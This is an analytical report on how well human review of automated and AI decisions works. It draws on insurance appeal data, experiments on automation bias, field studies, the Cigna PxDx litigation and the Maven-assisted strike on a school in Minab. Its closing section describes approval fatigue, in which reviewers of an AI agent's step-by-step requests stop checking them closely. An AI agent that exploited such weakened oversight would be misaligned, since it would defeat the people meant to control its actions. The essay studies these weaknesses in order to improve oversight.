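An appeal usually happens only if the affected person, or someone acting for her, asks for one, and in American health insurance people rarely do. Insurers often require doctors to get approval, known as prior authorisation, before providing certain treatments. In 2024, Medicare Advantage plans, the private plans that cover more than half of the people in the federal programme for older and disabled Americans, denied 4.1 million such requests in full or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed only 11.5% of the denials, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by the health policy research group KFF. Insurers reversed 80.7% of the appealed denials at least in part. Appeals therefore changed about 9% of all denials, and roughly 3.6 million denials were never appealed.

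KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* analyses the 2025 figures that insurers had to publish on their websites. It covers 14 insurers with about 71 million members (Advisory Board, 2026). Appeals were still rare. In Medicare Advantage, 67% succeeded, compared with 47% in the private plans that manage Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes (MedCity News, 2026). The 2024 analysis covered a different group of insurers, so these figures don't show that Medicare Advantage appeals have become less successful.

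People who buy insurance through HealthCare.gov, the federal marketplace, appeal even less often. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers denied about 85 million in-network claims for care that patients had already received. Patients appealed at least 262,982 of these denials, or roughly three in a thousand, and insurers upheld 66% of the denials on appeal. In a 2023 survey, 51% of consumers were unsure whether they had a right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert, and only 40% believed they did.

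These figures cover all denials, whether or not AI played a part, and they do not show how many were wrong. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, and KFF notes that some requests may have lacked a necessary document the first time. The unchallenged denials may therefore have been right more often than the appealed ones, but an insurer can't assume a denial was right just because nobody appealed it.

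Michigan is unusual because it went back and checked the MiDAS fraud findings that nobody had appealed. Appeals had settled 4,955 cases, about 7% of the total. The agency then reviewed the 62,784 unappealed findings and reversed about 70% of them.

Even a successful appeal may help only the person who brings it. From 2017, members of Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal ruled in individual cases that averaged income could not prove a Robodebt debt. The tribunal did not publish these decisions, and the government did not appeal them to the tribunal's higher level, where decisions were published. The government kept averaging other people's incomes for more than two years.

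## Whether reviewers catch the errors

A reviewer who sees a case in time and has the power to change it can still accept a wrong output or reject a correct one. Both mistakes count equally towards the final error rate.

### Automation bias and its opposite

Automation bias is the habit of checking an automated output too little. Researchers first described it in aviation and later found it among doctors using decision software, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?* It leads to two kinds of mistake, which *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* defines for clinical work. A person makes a commission error when she follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. She makes an omission error when she fails to act because the system didn't prompt her.

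A loan officer makes an error of commission if she refuses an applicant on the system's recommendation even though the bank statements on her desk show that the applicant never missed a payment. A radiologist who overlooks a tumour because the software did not mark it makes an error of omission. Omissions are harder to guard against because nothing draws the reviewer's attention to them. If an agency sends its staff only the cases that its system flags, they cannot notice the ones it missed.

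The opposite failure is algorithm aversion, in which people reject advice that would have improved their decisions. They may trust their first impression more, or prefer a different result. Algorithm aversion can look like healthy independence, since a reviewer who often overrides the system is clearly not rubber-stamping its advice.

### When review lowers the error rate

Call the AI system's error rate *e*, the reviewer's detection rate *d* and her false override rate *f*. She leaves a share 1 − *d* of the system's errors in place, and turns a share *f* of its correct outputs into new errors. The final error rate is therefore:

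*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Review helps only if she removes more errors than she adds, which means that *d·e* must exceed *f*(1 − *e*).

Suppose a system decides 10,000 cases and gets 5% of them wrong. A reviewer who catches 40% of the errors corrects 200 and leaves 300. If she also wrongly overrides 3% of the 9,500 correct outputs, she adds 285 errors, which brings the error rate to 5.85%, worse than with no review. If she wrongly overrides only 1%, she adds 95 errors and the rate falls to 3.95%. The break-even point is about 2.1%, so a small difference in how often she overrides correct outputs can determine whether review reduces errors or adds to them.

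The better the system, the less room she has. The table keeps her detection rate at 40%.

| AI system's error rate | False override rate above which review does harm | Final error rate if she wrongly overrides 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 12.8% |
| 5% | 2.1% | 3.95% |
| 1% | 0.4% | 1.59% |

A reviewer who greatly improves a poor system makes an excellent one worse, because she has few errors to catch and many correct outputs that she might wrongly change. She will probably also catch a smaller share of the errors. Jeremy Wolfe of Harvard Medical School, quoted in Diagnostic Imaging (2025) on breast screening, points out that people miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rarer.

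The formula assumes that a reviewer who detects an error corrects it properly. That is a safe assumption for a yes-or-no decision, where rejecting the wrong answer leaves the right one, but not for a diagnosis or the size of a care budget. If she notices 40% of the errors but replaces a quarter of those with another wrong answer, she corrects only 30%, and the error rate in the example rises from 3.95% to 4.45%. The formula also gives every error the same weight. An agency that thinks a wrongful refusal is four times as bad as a wrongful payment should calculate the two error rates separately and weight them.

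### Following wrong advice

Doctors were missing computers' mistakes long before the current systems. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites research from 2004 in which experienced physicians examining mammograms failed to overrule the computer in 33% to 48% of the cases where its advice was wrong.

A 2023 experiment produced much worse figures. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

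| Radiologists | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

In the formula, the last column is the detection rate, and 100% minus the middle column is the false override rate. With 30% of suggestions wrong, the inexperienced radiologists would have an error rate of 38%, which is worse than the suggestions alone, and the very experienced radiologists would have one of 29%, which is barely better. If the very experienced radiologists kept the same detection and false override rates with a system that was wrong only 5% of the time, they would raise its error rate to almost 20%.

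That last figure is surely too pessimistic. Radiologists grade mammograms on a scale with several categories, and many of their departures from a correct suggestion may have been small. *Augmentation or erosion?* also warns against applying the results directly to clinics, because the AI was simulated.

Later researchers tested a commercial AI tool. *Automation bias in action*, by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, describes how ten readers from the National Health Service's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read mammograms without help and then, six weeks later, with the tool. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports the results, which appeared in July 2026. When the tool missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, fell from 71% to 39%. Eye-tracking cameras showed that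 they also looked at those images slightly less.

False alarms had the opposite effect. Where the tool marked something harmless, the readers correctly cleared 39% of cases, up from 21% without it. This is possibly because the tool gave each mark a suspicion score, and a low score may have reassured a reader about something that already worried her. On one healthy mammogram, the marks had scores of only 10% and 35%, and the number of readers who raised a false alarm fell from six to two. The researchers advise developers to focus on reducing missed cancers, since people seem better able to dismiss a false alarm than to notice a cancer the tool missed. The tool was wrong on 28 of the 60 test cases, far more than a reader would meet on an ordinary day.

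An AI system can also get steadily worse while people are using it. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether doctors notice when a system breaks down. The 48 participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The paper calls them physicians, although over a third were final-year medical students. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but its recommendations were right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the ten after that, and none of the last ten.

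In the first block, participants were right 81% of the time, less often than the AI alone. They must have rejected at least 9.5% of its correct answers, and more if they caught any of its errors. In the last block, the AI was always wrong and there were only two possible answers, so participants were right whenever they rejected its answer. They did this 58% of the time, which is not much better than the 50% expected from guessing.

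Half the participants classified each sound before seeing the AI's recommendation. Their unaided accuracy stayed about the same throughout, so the sounds had not become harder, but bad advice changed their answers. Only six of the 48 reported afterwards that the system had become less reliable, and 18 did so when the researchers asked directly about changes.

The experiment was harder than practice in some ways, because a hospital would give doctors more to go on than a recording, such as the patient's other symptoms. But a real system might also fail more subtly, over months, with tired staff and full waiting rooms, which would make its errors harder to catch than those in the experiment. Experience made no difference here, although *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that junior doctors agree with wrong outputs more often than experienced ones.

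### Rejecting good advice

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports one of the largest experiments on human oversight. The researchers first had 528 people do timed sums and play a game in which they could repay a loan or keep the money. They trained AI models on this data to predict who would perform well. Then 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy each saw 12 pairs of these people and chose whom to hire or lend to.

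Some of the professionals chose without AI. Others received grades from a "generic" AI, which took gender and nationality into account, or from a "fair" one, which did not. The researchers told AI users which kind they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals' pay depended on how their chosen applicants had performed, and most would have earned more by always following either AI. But even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, the professionals picked that applicant only about 55% of the time, and they earned no more than people without AI. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that this was algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

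The advice still had some influence. Professionals who chose without AI slightly favoured women, while those advised by the generic AI, which strongly favoured men, discriminated against women. The fair AI removed the gender gap but not the nationality bias. The professionals were equally likely to follow either AI's advice, whereas a good safeguard would have filtered out the discriminatory advice and let the fair advice through.

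American judges also often override risk scores, but with less harm. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides at a first hearing whether to release an arrested person without payment or require cash bail. A scoring tool, the Public Safety Assessment, produced a recommendation in each of about 1,900 cases, but the judge saw it in only about half of them, chosen at random. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 70% of the cases where the judge had not seen it and 76% of the cases where the judge had. When the two differed, the recommendation was usually harsher.

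Measuring whether the recommendations helped is hard, because nobody can observe what a person required to post bail would have done if released without payment. Random assignment solves this problem. Suppose 80 out of 100 people in each group would stay out of trouble if released. If the judge releases 60 of those 80 without the tool and 65 with it, bail is unnecessary for 20 people without the tool and 15 with it. The researchers don't know the true figure, but the difference is five whatever it is.

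On this measure, the recommendations did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy. Always following the tool would have been worse than leaving the decision to the judge, mainly because the tool recommended cash bail for too many people who would have caused no trouble. The judge's overrides therefore protected some defendants from the tool's errors.

Other courts have had similar experiences. A 2018 study by Stevenson, cited in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), found that judges in Kentucky adjusted their decisions when they began to receive risk scores but later drifted back to their old habits. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed the research on bail and sentencing and concluded that risk tools have had at most modest effects on judges' decisions. They found little evidence about when overriding a tool improves a decision, even though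 overrides are common.

Doctors can be reluctant to take good advice from a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes physicians who dismissed accurate suggestions in favour of their own first impressions. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* summarises a randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well by itself.

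### Who should judge first

If an AI's output influences how a reviewer reads the file, the obvious remedy is to make her record her own judgement before she sees the output. Psychologists call this cognitive forcing, and Buçinca and colleagues found in a 2021 experiment that such techniques can reduce over-reliance on AI.

Schlicker and colleagues expected the same in their study of heart sounds. They randomly assigned half the participants to classify each recording before seeing the AI's recommendation, and let them revise their answer afterwards. Judging first did not help overall. In the last block, when the AI was always wrong, participants who judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer from the start.

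With 24 people in each group, that gap is weak evidence that judging first does harm, but better evidence that judging first is not enough. The participants' confidence in their own diagnoses fell faster than their trust in the AI. They had heard that the AI was 96% accurate, so they may have taken each disagreement as a sign that they were wrong. That inference would have been sensible if the accuracy figure had still been true.

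*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a different arrangement, used in the ScreenTrustCAD study. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and the AI acted as an independent third reader. If its risk score was high enough, the case went to a consensus conference even when neither radiologist had flagged it. This worked better than conventional reading. No radiologist had to choose alone between her own opinion and the AI's, because other people helped review disagreements.

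DWP never shows its employees the advances model's score, so the score cannot sway them, but they also lose any useful information it might have given them. A clinic can reverse the roles and have the AI check the person's work. In *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, Kim (2026) reports from Nairobi on a tool that examines clinicians' notes. The clinician still makes the first judgement, but she can dismiss a correct warning.

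### Where people have improved the result

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used a risk score since 2016 to help staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time, a technical fault caused the tool to display some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined whether staff noticed. Staff were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even where they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

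Cheng and colleagues (2022) later studied the same office and compared the staff's decisions with those the algorithm alone would have made. The gap between the rates at which Black and white children were selected for investigation was 9% with the staff and would have been 20% under the algorithm alone. The effect on accuracy was less clear, so the study is better evidence about fairness than about errors.

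Recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, have also reduced an AI system's bias. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies that recruiters handled between April 2023 and July 2025. For each vacancy, the system recommended 100 candidates from a database of CVs with names, photographs and gender removed. Recruiters could view or skip these recommendations before searching the database themselves.

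The researchers divided the share of available women whom recruiters contacted by the same share for men, so a ratio of 1 means equal treatment. Automatically contacting the system's top candidates would have given a ratio of 0.70. Recruiters who skipped the recommendations had a ratio of 0.81, and those who looked at them first had a ratio of 0.85.

Part of that improvement came from reviewing the list, since the candidates recruiters picked from it had a ratio of 0.79. The candidates they then found themselves did better, at 0.88. Recruiters here could do more than approve or reject the system's suggestions, and most of the benefit over working alone came from the extra searching.

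The comparison has a serious weakness because recruiters chose when to use the recommendations. They may have skipped them for the kinds of job in which women were already less likely to be contacted. A fairer list is also not necessarily more accurate, though candidates were no less likely to respond positively when the list was fairer. Kaya works for Jobindex.

Breast screening has the strongest field evidence that people and AI can perform well together. In Sweden's randomised MASAI trial, AI software sent high-risk mammograms to two radiologists and the rest to one, and advised the radiologists as they read. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that this approach found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women screened, compared with 5.0 under the usual system, and cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. False alarms did not rise significantly. The AI group also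 had 12% fewer cancers detected between screenings, though that difference could be due to chance.

MASAI is consistent with the laboratory studies in which radiologists overlooked the cancers that the AI had missed. It compared radiologists who had AI with radiologists who did not, and those with AI did better. That result doesn't show how many of the AI's mistakes the radiologists caught. They may have caught few and still done better overall, because the AI found many cancers they would otherwise have missed.

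### What separates the successes from the failures

The staff in Allegheny had information the tool lacked, because they heard what the caller said. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi say that judges, too, can see things a risk score leaves out, such as remorse and gang tattoos. They add that judges also respond to things that predict very little, such as a defendant's demeanour, so extra information can mislead as well as help.

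By design, the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment saw only the facts that the AI had used, so their overrides could reflect little except their own preferences. A loan officer who sees only the credit file is in the same position. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people also defer more when an output is hard to verify, which is consistent with the experiments on explanations.

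The reviewer's skill relative to the AI's matters at least as much. Suppose an AI is right in 95% of yes-or-no decisions, a reviewer working alone is right in 85%, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 10,000 cases they will disagree 1,850 times, and the AI will be right in 1,425 of those cases and the reviewer in 425. If she always insists on her own view, she will catch 85% of the AI's errors but triple the total number of mistakes, from 500 to 1,500. She improves the result only if she can tell which disagreements she is right about. If the two accuracy figures were reversed, she would be right to insist on her own view every time.

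*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, found this pattern across many fields. The experiments measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than whichever was better alone. It tended to do better than either when people were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI when the AI was more accurate. The heart sound study fits this pattern, since participants made the results worse than the AI's own while the AI was accurate and partly compensated for its errors once it was inaccurate. The Dane County results fit too, because pretrial risk tools are fairly weak predictors and a judge can easily have information the tools lack. In one review, the tools scored between 0.64 and 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.

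The meta-analysis covered work published up to mid-2023, before most of today's AI systems existed. Better systems make the unfavourable case more common, as the formula shows.

The kind of task also made a difference. Vaccaro and colleagues found losses when people and AI made decisions together, and considerably better results when they created something, such as a text. A person editing a draft can keep the good parts and rewrite the rest, while a reviewer of a yes-or-no decision has to accept or reject it whole. The Jobindex recruiters were closer to editors, as are cardiologists who check AI-written reports on heart ultrasounds. Buzby (2026), in *AI-interpreted echocardiograms comparable to human reports, may halve reading time*, reports a trial in which cardiologists could not tell AI drafts from human ones. This suggests the drafts were good, but a cardiologist who can't tell whether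 an AI wrote a report may not look harder for the mistakes an AI is likely to make.

Reviewers also need feedback to learn when to trust a system, but for many decisions the feedback is poor. Jobindex's recruiters can see how many candidates respond positively. By contrast, a judge hears if someone she released fails to appear in court, but never finds out whether someone she detained would have appeared. Similarly, a lender doesn't learn whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study complained that they could not tell whether their decisions or the AI's had turned out well, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

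Reviewers may miss an AI's errors even when they can see the outcomes. Digital Health Insights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026) describes two experiments in which doctors treated imaginary patients. An AI wrongly classified some patients as highly sensitive to a drug and others as less so, and recommended more doses for the supposedly sensitive ones. The drug worked equally well in both groups, but the doctors judged it more effective where the AI had said it would be. In the other experiment, patients recovered just as often without the drug, but the doctors did not notice that it had no effect. When most patients receive a treatment and many would recover anyway, it is easy to credit the treatment. The doctors needed to deliberately compare treated and untreated patients, and a caseworker who sees only her own files will rarely be able to make such a comparison.

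### How realistic the tests were

Much of this research puts people in situations unlike their jobs. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises the field for relying on theory or on controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks. The table separates studies of real decisions from the others.

| Study | Setting | Time and authority | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dane County | Real bail hearings | The judge's normal time and full authority | No gain in accuracy from the tool, but the judge did better than the tool alone |
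| Allegheny County | Real reports about children | Normal working time, with a supervisor's approval for some overrides | Staff followed wrong scores less often |
| Jobindex | Real vacancies | Normal workload, with less time per job in busy periods, and a free choice of candidates | Fairer than the AI or the recruiters alone |
| MASAI | Real breast screening | Routine clinical work | More cancers found with less reading |
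| Gaudeul and colleagues | Paid online task | A free choice, but no real jobs or loans | Equally likely to follow fair and discriminatory advice |
| Schlicker and colleagues | Recorded heart sounds | Unlimited replays and a free choice, but no patient | Worse than the AI at first, and later worse than unaided |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Test set with a simulated AI | A free choice of grade, but no effect on patients | Accuracy fell sharply when the AI was wrong |

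People did better in the studies of real work than in the laboratory. They had more information and usually more experience with the tool, so the laboratory results may underestimate how well people do. But workplaces differ, and the four in the table gave their staff real authority over the result. None had a reviewer handling hundreds of near-identical refusals a day, which is the situation that worries critics most.

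The field studies also measured different outcomes from the laboratory studies. They compared fairness, cancers found or overall accuracy, and mostly did not count how many of the AI's errors people corrected and how many correct outputs they changed to wrong ones. An employer therefore can't use any of them to tell whether its own reviewers are above or below the break-even point.

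## Authority, time and training

In the field studies where people worked well with AI, staff had real power over the result, which many reviewers lack. An organisation can truthfully say that a trained employee with authority to decide looks at every refusal, even if her software makes disagreeing awkward, she has a few seconds per case and her training was an online quiz. It is therefore safer to define authority, time and training by what the reviewer can do on an ordinary working day.

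### Power to change a result, stop the system and ask questions

A reviewer with authority can change the outcome of the case in front of her. If the system is going wrong for many people, she can stop it or quickly reach someone who can. She can also get information missing from the file, for instance by phoning the claimant or asking an employer for pay records. Formal authority often includes only the power to change the outcome of a single case.

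After the government cancelled exams in 2020 because of the pandemic, England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to award grades. Teachers predicted each pupil's grade and ranked the pupils in each subject. In larger classes, the algorithm did not use the predictions and based grades largely on the ranking and the school's past results. A brilliant pupil at a school that rarely got top grades was therefore unlikely to receive one. About 40% of A-level grades were lower than teachers had predicted, and EDPS notes that the effect was worse for disadvantaged students.

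Many people were involved in Ofqual's grading process, but few had any power over it. Teachers knew the pupils but could not change a grade. Ofqual's external advisory group could not alter how the regulator applied the algorithm, according to the EDPS. The Royal Statistical Society offered to help review the model, but faced non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement.

Ministers could stop the system, and did so four days after the A-level results came out, following protests. Pupils then received their teachers' predictions unless the algorithm had given them a higher grade. The predictions were generous, and the share of A-level grades at A or A* rose from about 25% in 2019 to 38%. Instead of giving teachers full control, letting them challenge particular grades with evidence before results day might have corrected the worst cases without inflating the rest.

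From 2014, Polish job centres used a computer system to sort unemployed people into three profiles, based on their personal details and interview answers. The profile determined what help they could get. People in the third profile, whom the system rated as furthest from finding work, could get very little. Clerks had the power to change the profile but did so in only 0.58% of cases, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. The group attributed this to lack of time, fear of supervisors and a belief that the computer was objective. In 2018 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the scheme because a regulation, rather than a statute, defined the data it used. The government later abandoned the scheme.

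The clerks' low override rate does not prove that they were rubber-stamping. Reviewers override a share *e·d* + (1 − *e*)*f* of all cases, where, as before, *e* is the error rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false override rate. If the system was wrong in 0.58% of cases, clerks who caught every wrong profile and left every correct one alone would have had an override rate of 0.58%. If it was wrong in 10% of cases, the clerks caught at most 5.8% of its mistakes.

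A short interview that sorts people into three groups is unlikely to be right more than 99% of the time, so the Polish clerks probably missed most of the mistakes. But that conclusion depends on a judgement about the system's accuracy as well as on the override rate. The rate may also understate how often clerks disagreed, since a clerk who disliked a profile could have recorded the answers differently to get another one. A high override rate proves little either, since the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment often rejected the AI's advice and gained nothing by it.

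Changes in a reviewer's behaviour are more informative. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) suggests tracking whether reviewers disagree with the system less often as they tire, and whether they spend longer on complicated cases than on simple ones. If cases arrive in random order, the system should be equally accurate throughout the day, so a steady fall in overrides would suggest that reviewers have stopped looking closely. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the data to judge staff performance.

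### 1.2 seconds per claim

A reviewer has enough time if her working hours allow her to read the information that could decide the case, obtain what is missing and think about it before the decision takes effect. Formally, a case counts as reviewed once she signs it, however quickly she did so.

The best-known example of fast signing comes from Cigna, one of America's largest health insurers. In March 2023 ProPublica reported on Cigna's PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") system, which compares each claim with a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepts for particular illnesses. If the diagnosis doesn't match, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor on Cigna's staff, to sign the denial. Internal documents showed that these doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said the doctors signed denials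 in batches without opening patients' files, and one said that a batch of 50 took only 10 seconds.

One doctor denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. Spending 1.2 seconds on each would take about 40 hours, while spending ten minutes on each would take more than 20,000 hours, or roughly ten years of full-time work.

One of the denied claims was for a $350 blood test taken by Nick van Terheyden, a physician. His doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency, and the test confirmed it. Van Terheyden appealed, but a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, even though this was his first test. An independent reviewer then read his medical record and, seven months after the test, found that it had been necessary, and Cigna paid. More time alone might not have prevented the first denial. Two former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that the claims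 sent to doctors for denial lacked even basic information such as the patient's gender.

Cigna disputes much of this account. Hilton (2025), in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, quotes a company statement that PxDx speeds up payments, involves no AI or algorithm, and applies only after patients have had their treatment. In its formal answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". But a doctor's signature after 1.2 seconds is equally weak evidence of medical judgement whether a machine learning model or a simple list picked the claims.

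Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), in which both sides summarised their positions for the court. The company says its medical directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the relevant coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. It also says they would overturn denials on appeal if patients supplied evidence that the care was necessary. According to ProPublica, a Cigna document estimated that only 5% of people would appeal.

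### What the courts have established so far

Six patients brought the lawsuit in California in 2023. Their insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because doctors approved the denials. The judge rejected this argument in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He held that the plan clearly requires more than a doctor who "pushes the button" after an algorithm has made the decision. On the California law that reserves such denials for licensed professionals, he wrote that doctors who allegedly spend 1.2 seconds on each request cannot even oversee the algorithm.

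This ruling supports the argument that review takes time. Neither the plan nor the law specifies how long a review must take, but the judge inferred from what a medical decision is that a doctor cannot make one in about a second. However, a judge deciding whether to dismiss a case must assume that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the ruling doesn't establish that Cigna's doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each claim.

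The judge sided with Cigna on other points and dismissed the claims for the unpaid benefits themselves. He also found that three of the six patients could not sue over PxDx, because Cigna had provided evidence that their claims never went through it and the patients had provided none to the contrary. Patients who suspect an automated refusal can easily be wrong, and only the insurer has the records that show how a claim was handled.

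The case is moving slowly. According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed by both sides in August, Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents and lawyers were still questioning witnesses. The patients had not yet asked the court to let them sue on behalf of everyone affected by PxDx. The trial date was 30 November 2027, more than four and a half years after ProPublica's report.

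### How many reviewers it would take

The number of cases an organisation reviews and the number of reviewers it employs determine the most time each case can get on average. The table shows how many reviewers an organisation would need for different review times per case if it reviews 2,000 cases a day and each reviewer spends seven hours a day on cases.

| Time per case | Total reviewing time | Reviewers needed |
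|---|---|---|
| 1.2 seconds | 40 minutes | 1, for less than an hour |
| 1 minute | 33 hours | 5 |
| 10 minutes | 333 hours | 48 |
| 20 minutes for 200 difficult cases, 1 minute for the rest | 97 hours | 14 |

If the organisation has three reviewers, each case gets at most about 38 seconds on average, whatever its policy. The option in the last row takes less reviewer time than giving everyone ten minutes, but it requires a reliable way to identify difficult cases. A false missed payment on a credit file looks exactly like a true one, so the applicant's case could easily be classed as simple.

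Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created PxDx, told ProPublica that manual review would be an "administrative hassle" and require many more doctors. He also argued that refusing unnecessary care benefits everyone by lowering the cost of health insurance. He has a point, since insurers that pay every claim without question pass the cost on to their members.

But Cigna's figures suggest that some review might have been affordable. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list, and estimated that this would produce 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million. That is about $135 per denial. If a doctor's time costs $180 an hour, a ten-minute review would cost $30, and Cigna would still save over $100 per denial. Former executives told ProPublica that the usual process, with review by a nurse and then a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars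 per denial. At that price, it would be cheaper to pay for the test.

A better defence of fast review is that comparing a code with a list takes very little judgement. If the list is medically sound and the codes are right, ten minutes of a doctor's time adds almost nothing, and the organisation should spend that time checking the list. But then the safeguards are the work that went into the list and the appeal process, and telling a patient that a doctor found his test unnecessary misleads him about what happened.

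### Checking targets in war

Nobody can reverse a military strike on appeal, so checks have to work beforehand. Palantir's Maven Smart System analyses data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports to identify possible targets for American forces. The commentary *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) says Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

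A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but each target could have had more than 86 seconds of attention, because many teams can work at once and planners may have prepared some targets long before. If each target needed three hours of an analyst's time, 375 analysts could handle 1,000 targets in one eight-hour shift. An outsider can't tell from the strike rate alone whether the reviewers had enough time, and would also need to know how many there were, when they started and what they had to check.

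On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, missiles hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab. A UN mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the American strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The newsletter *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), which is openly hostile to the Trump administration, summarises a Bloomberg investigation that cites officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review. These officials said flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI had contributed to the strike.

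Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. All of these statements could be true, because software can correctly process an old picture of a building, and a person can approve the resulting target without knowing that the building has changed.

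The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, so the public did not know what Maven displayed, who approved the strike, how long they looked or whether they could have asked for newer images. If the images were out of date, spending longer on them would not have revealed the school. The reviewer would have needed the authority to get recent information and delay the strike until it arrived, and the staffing cuts may have left fewer people to provide it.

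American commanders have reportedly responded with stricter procedures and more AI. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026) reports that US Central Command now uses AI more widely to verify intelligence. That could be an improvement if the second system uses different and more recent data, but two systems that rely on the same old image will probably make the same mistake.

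Supporters of Maven argue that it makes targeting more accurate and so reduces harm to civilians. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, finds no evidence of either benefit. Civilian deaths rose after the military introduced Maven, but this doesn't prove that Maven caused the increase, since the number and kind of strikes also affect the toll.

### Approving what an AI agent does

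Offices can also run short of reviewing time if they use AI agents that ask permission for each step. Suppose a benefits agency's agent collects wage records, updates claimants' files and drafts decision letters, and asks a caseworker for approval 200 times a day. If each request takes two minutes to check, she spends six hours and 40 minutes on them, and might as well do the work herself. She could finish in about 33 minutes by giving each request ten seconds, but she wouldn't be checking them properly.

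She will probably drift towards ten seconds. If one request in 500 is harmful, she meets one every two and a half days on average, and from the hundreds of harmless approvals in between she learns to think that approving is safe. Mitchell and colleagues call this "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. They cite research on experienced software developers who save time by assuming that an agent will do what its plan says, or that its code is right if it passes automated tests. These shortcuts usually work, so people have little reason to abandon them before something goes wrong.

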